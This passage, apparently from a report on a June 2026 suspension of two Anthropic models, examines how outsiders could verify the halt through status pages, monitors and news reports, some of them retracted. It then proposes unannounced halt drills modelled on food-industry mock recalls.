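Anthropic's status page recorded the company's announcement rather than a measurement. IsDown's copy of the page lists only the Claude website and Anthropic's API as affected, so it provides no evidence about Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry. IsDown also classed the incident as "minor", although Anthropic had cut off two models worldwide.

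AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* was better suited to showing whether the model had come back. The site called Fable 5 every five minutes through Anthropic's API and OpenRouter, a service that resells many models, and reported the latest result. It could show that Fable 5 was still off on those two routes, but it didn't test Mythos 5 or the partner clouds.

Documentation was a poor guide to availability. On 11 June, AWS's page for Fable 5 listed the model's lifecycle as "Active", and a copy saved that day would still have shown "Active" a week later. The label refers to a model's planned retirement, so it could be accurate even while every request failed.

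Some news sites made the most serious mistake, reporting that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June. Some of these reports said it had come back with identity checks and nationality-based blocks. On 22 June the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions replaced its own story with *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026), noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. It also withdrew a second article that had reported the API was back.

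Octagon AI gave the false date even after Tech Jacks Solutions had retracted its story. Its prediction-market analysis stated that Anthropic had restored basic access on 18 June, and used this to explain a fall in the market's odds on 23 June, at least a day after the retraction. A reporter with an API account could have tested the claim in a minute by sending the model a request. One refusal would not have ruled out a limited return for selected customers, but it would have been a good reason not to report a general one.

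### Rehearsing a halt

A company can run drills to learn how long a halt takes before it has to order a real one. An observer from outside the operations team chooses a test model that every channel serves and no customer relies on. She sets up accounts that call it every ten seconds, without telling staff which accounts are hers. Then she orders the halt without warning, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the partners have to respond as they would in an emergency.

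The June suspension was not a drill, but the same measures show how much of it remains unknown to outsiders.

| Measure | How the observer obtains it | Public evidence from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last answer in each channel | Automated calls | 4 hours 37 minutes for one API account; no measurement elsewhere |
| Requests answered after the order | Router logs from every operator | None |
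| Residual service | A search of other names, sessions, batch jobs and caches after staff declare the model off | None |
| Harm to other models | Automated calls to those models | They stayed on sale, though Opus 4.8 had errors that night |
| Time to restore each channel | Automated calls after permission to resume | Back on Anthropic's own products on 1 July; partly back on Bedrock that morning |

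The score should include the slowest channel and the total number of requests answered after the order, not just an average time.

The search for residual service is harder to score because the observer doesn't know how much there is to find. She can estimate the number of leftovers by planting some herself. Suppose she hides ten, such as an extra name for the model or a forgotten test server, and the staff find eight of them along with 12 real ones. If real leftovers are as easy to find as planted ones, the staff found about 80% of the real ones too. There were then about 12/0.8 = 15 real leftovers, and about three are still running. Real ones may well be harder to find, so three is probably an underestimate.

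Food companies have long run similar exercises, called mock recalls. Staff choose a batch, pretend it is contaminated, and trace its ingredients back to suppliers and its products forward to customers. BRCGS, a food-safety standard that many retailers require of their suppliers, calls for companies to test this tracing at least once a year and to complete a full trace within four hours. Staff also have to reconcile quantities, so if a factory made 1,000 cases and they can account for only 960, they have to find the other 40.

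For real recalls, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines also set levels for checking that customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the company contacts 100%, 10%, 2% or some other share of those customers.

An AI developer could adopt the yearly test and the fixed time limit, and require confirmation from every partner that serves a dangerous model. Reconciling quantities would work less well than it does in a factory's warehouse, where a missing case shows up as a shortfall in the count. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so an unrecorded copy causes no shortfall.
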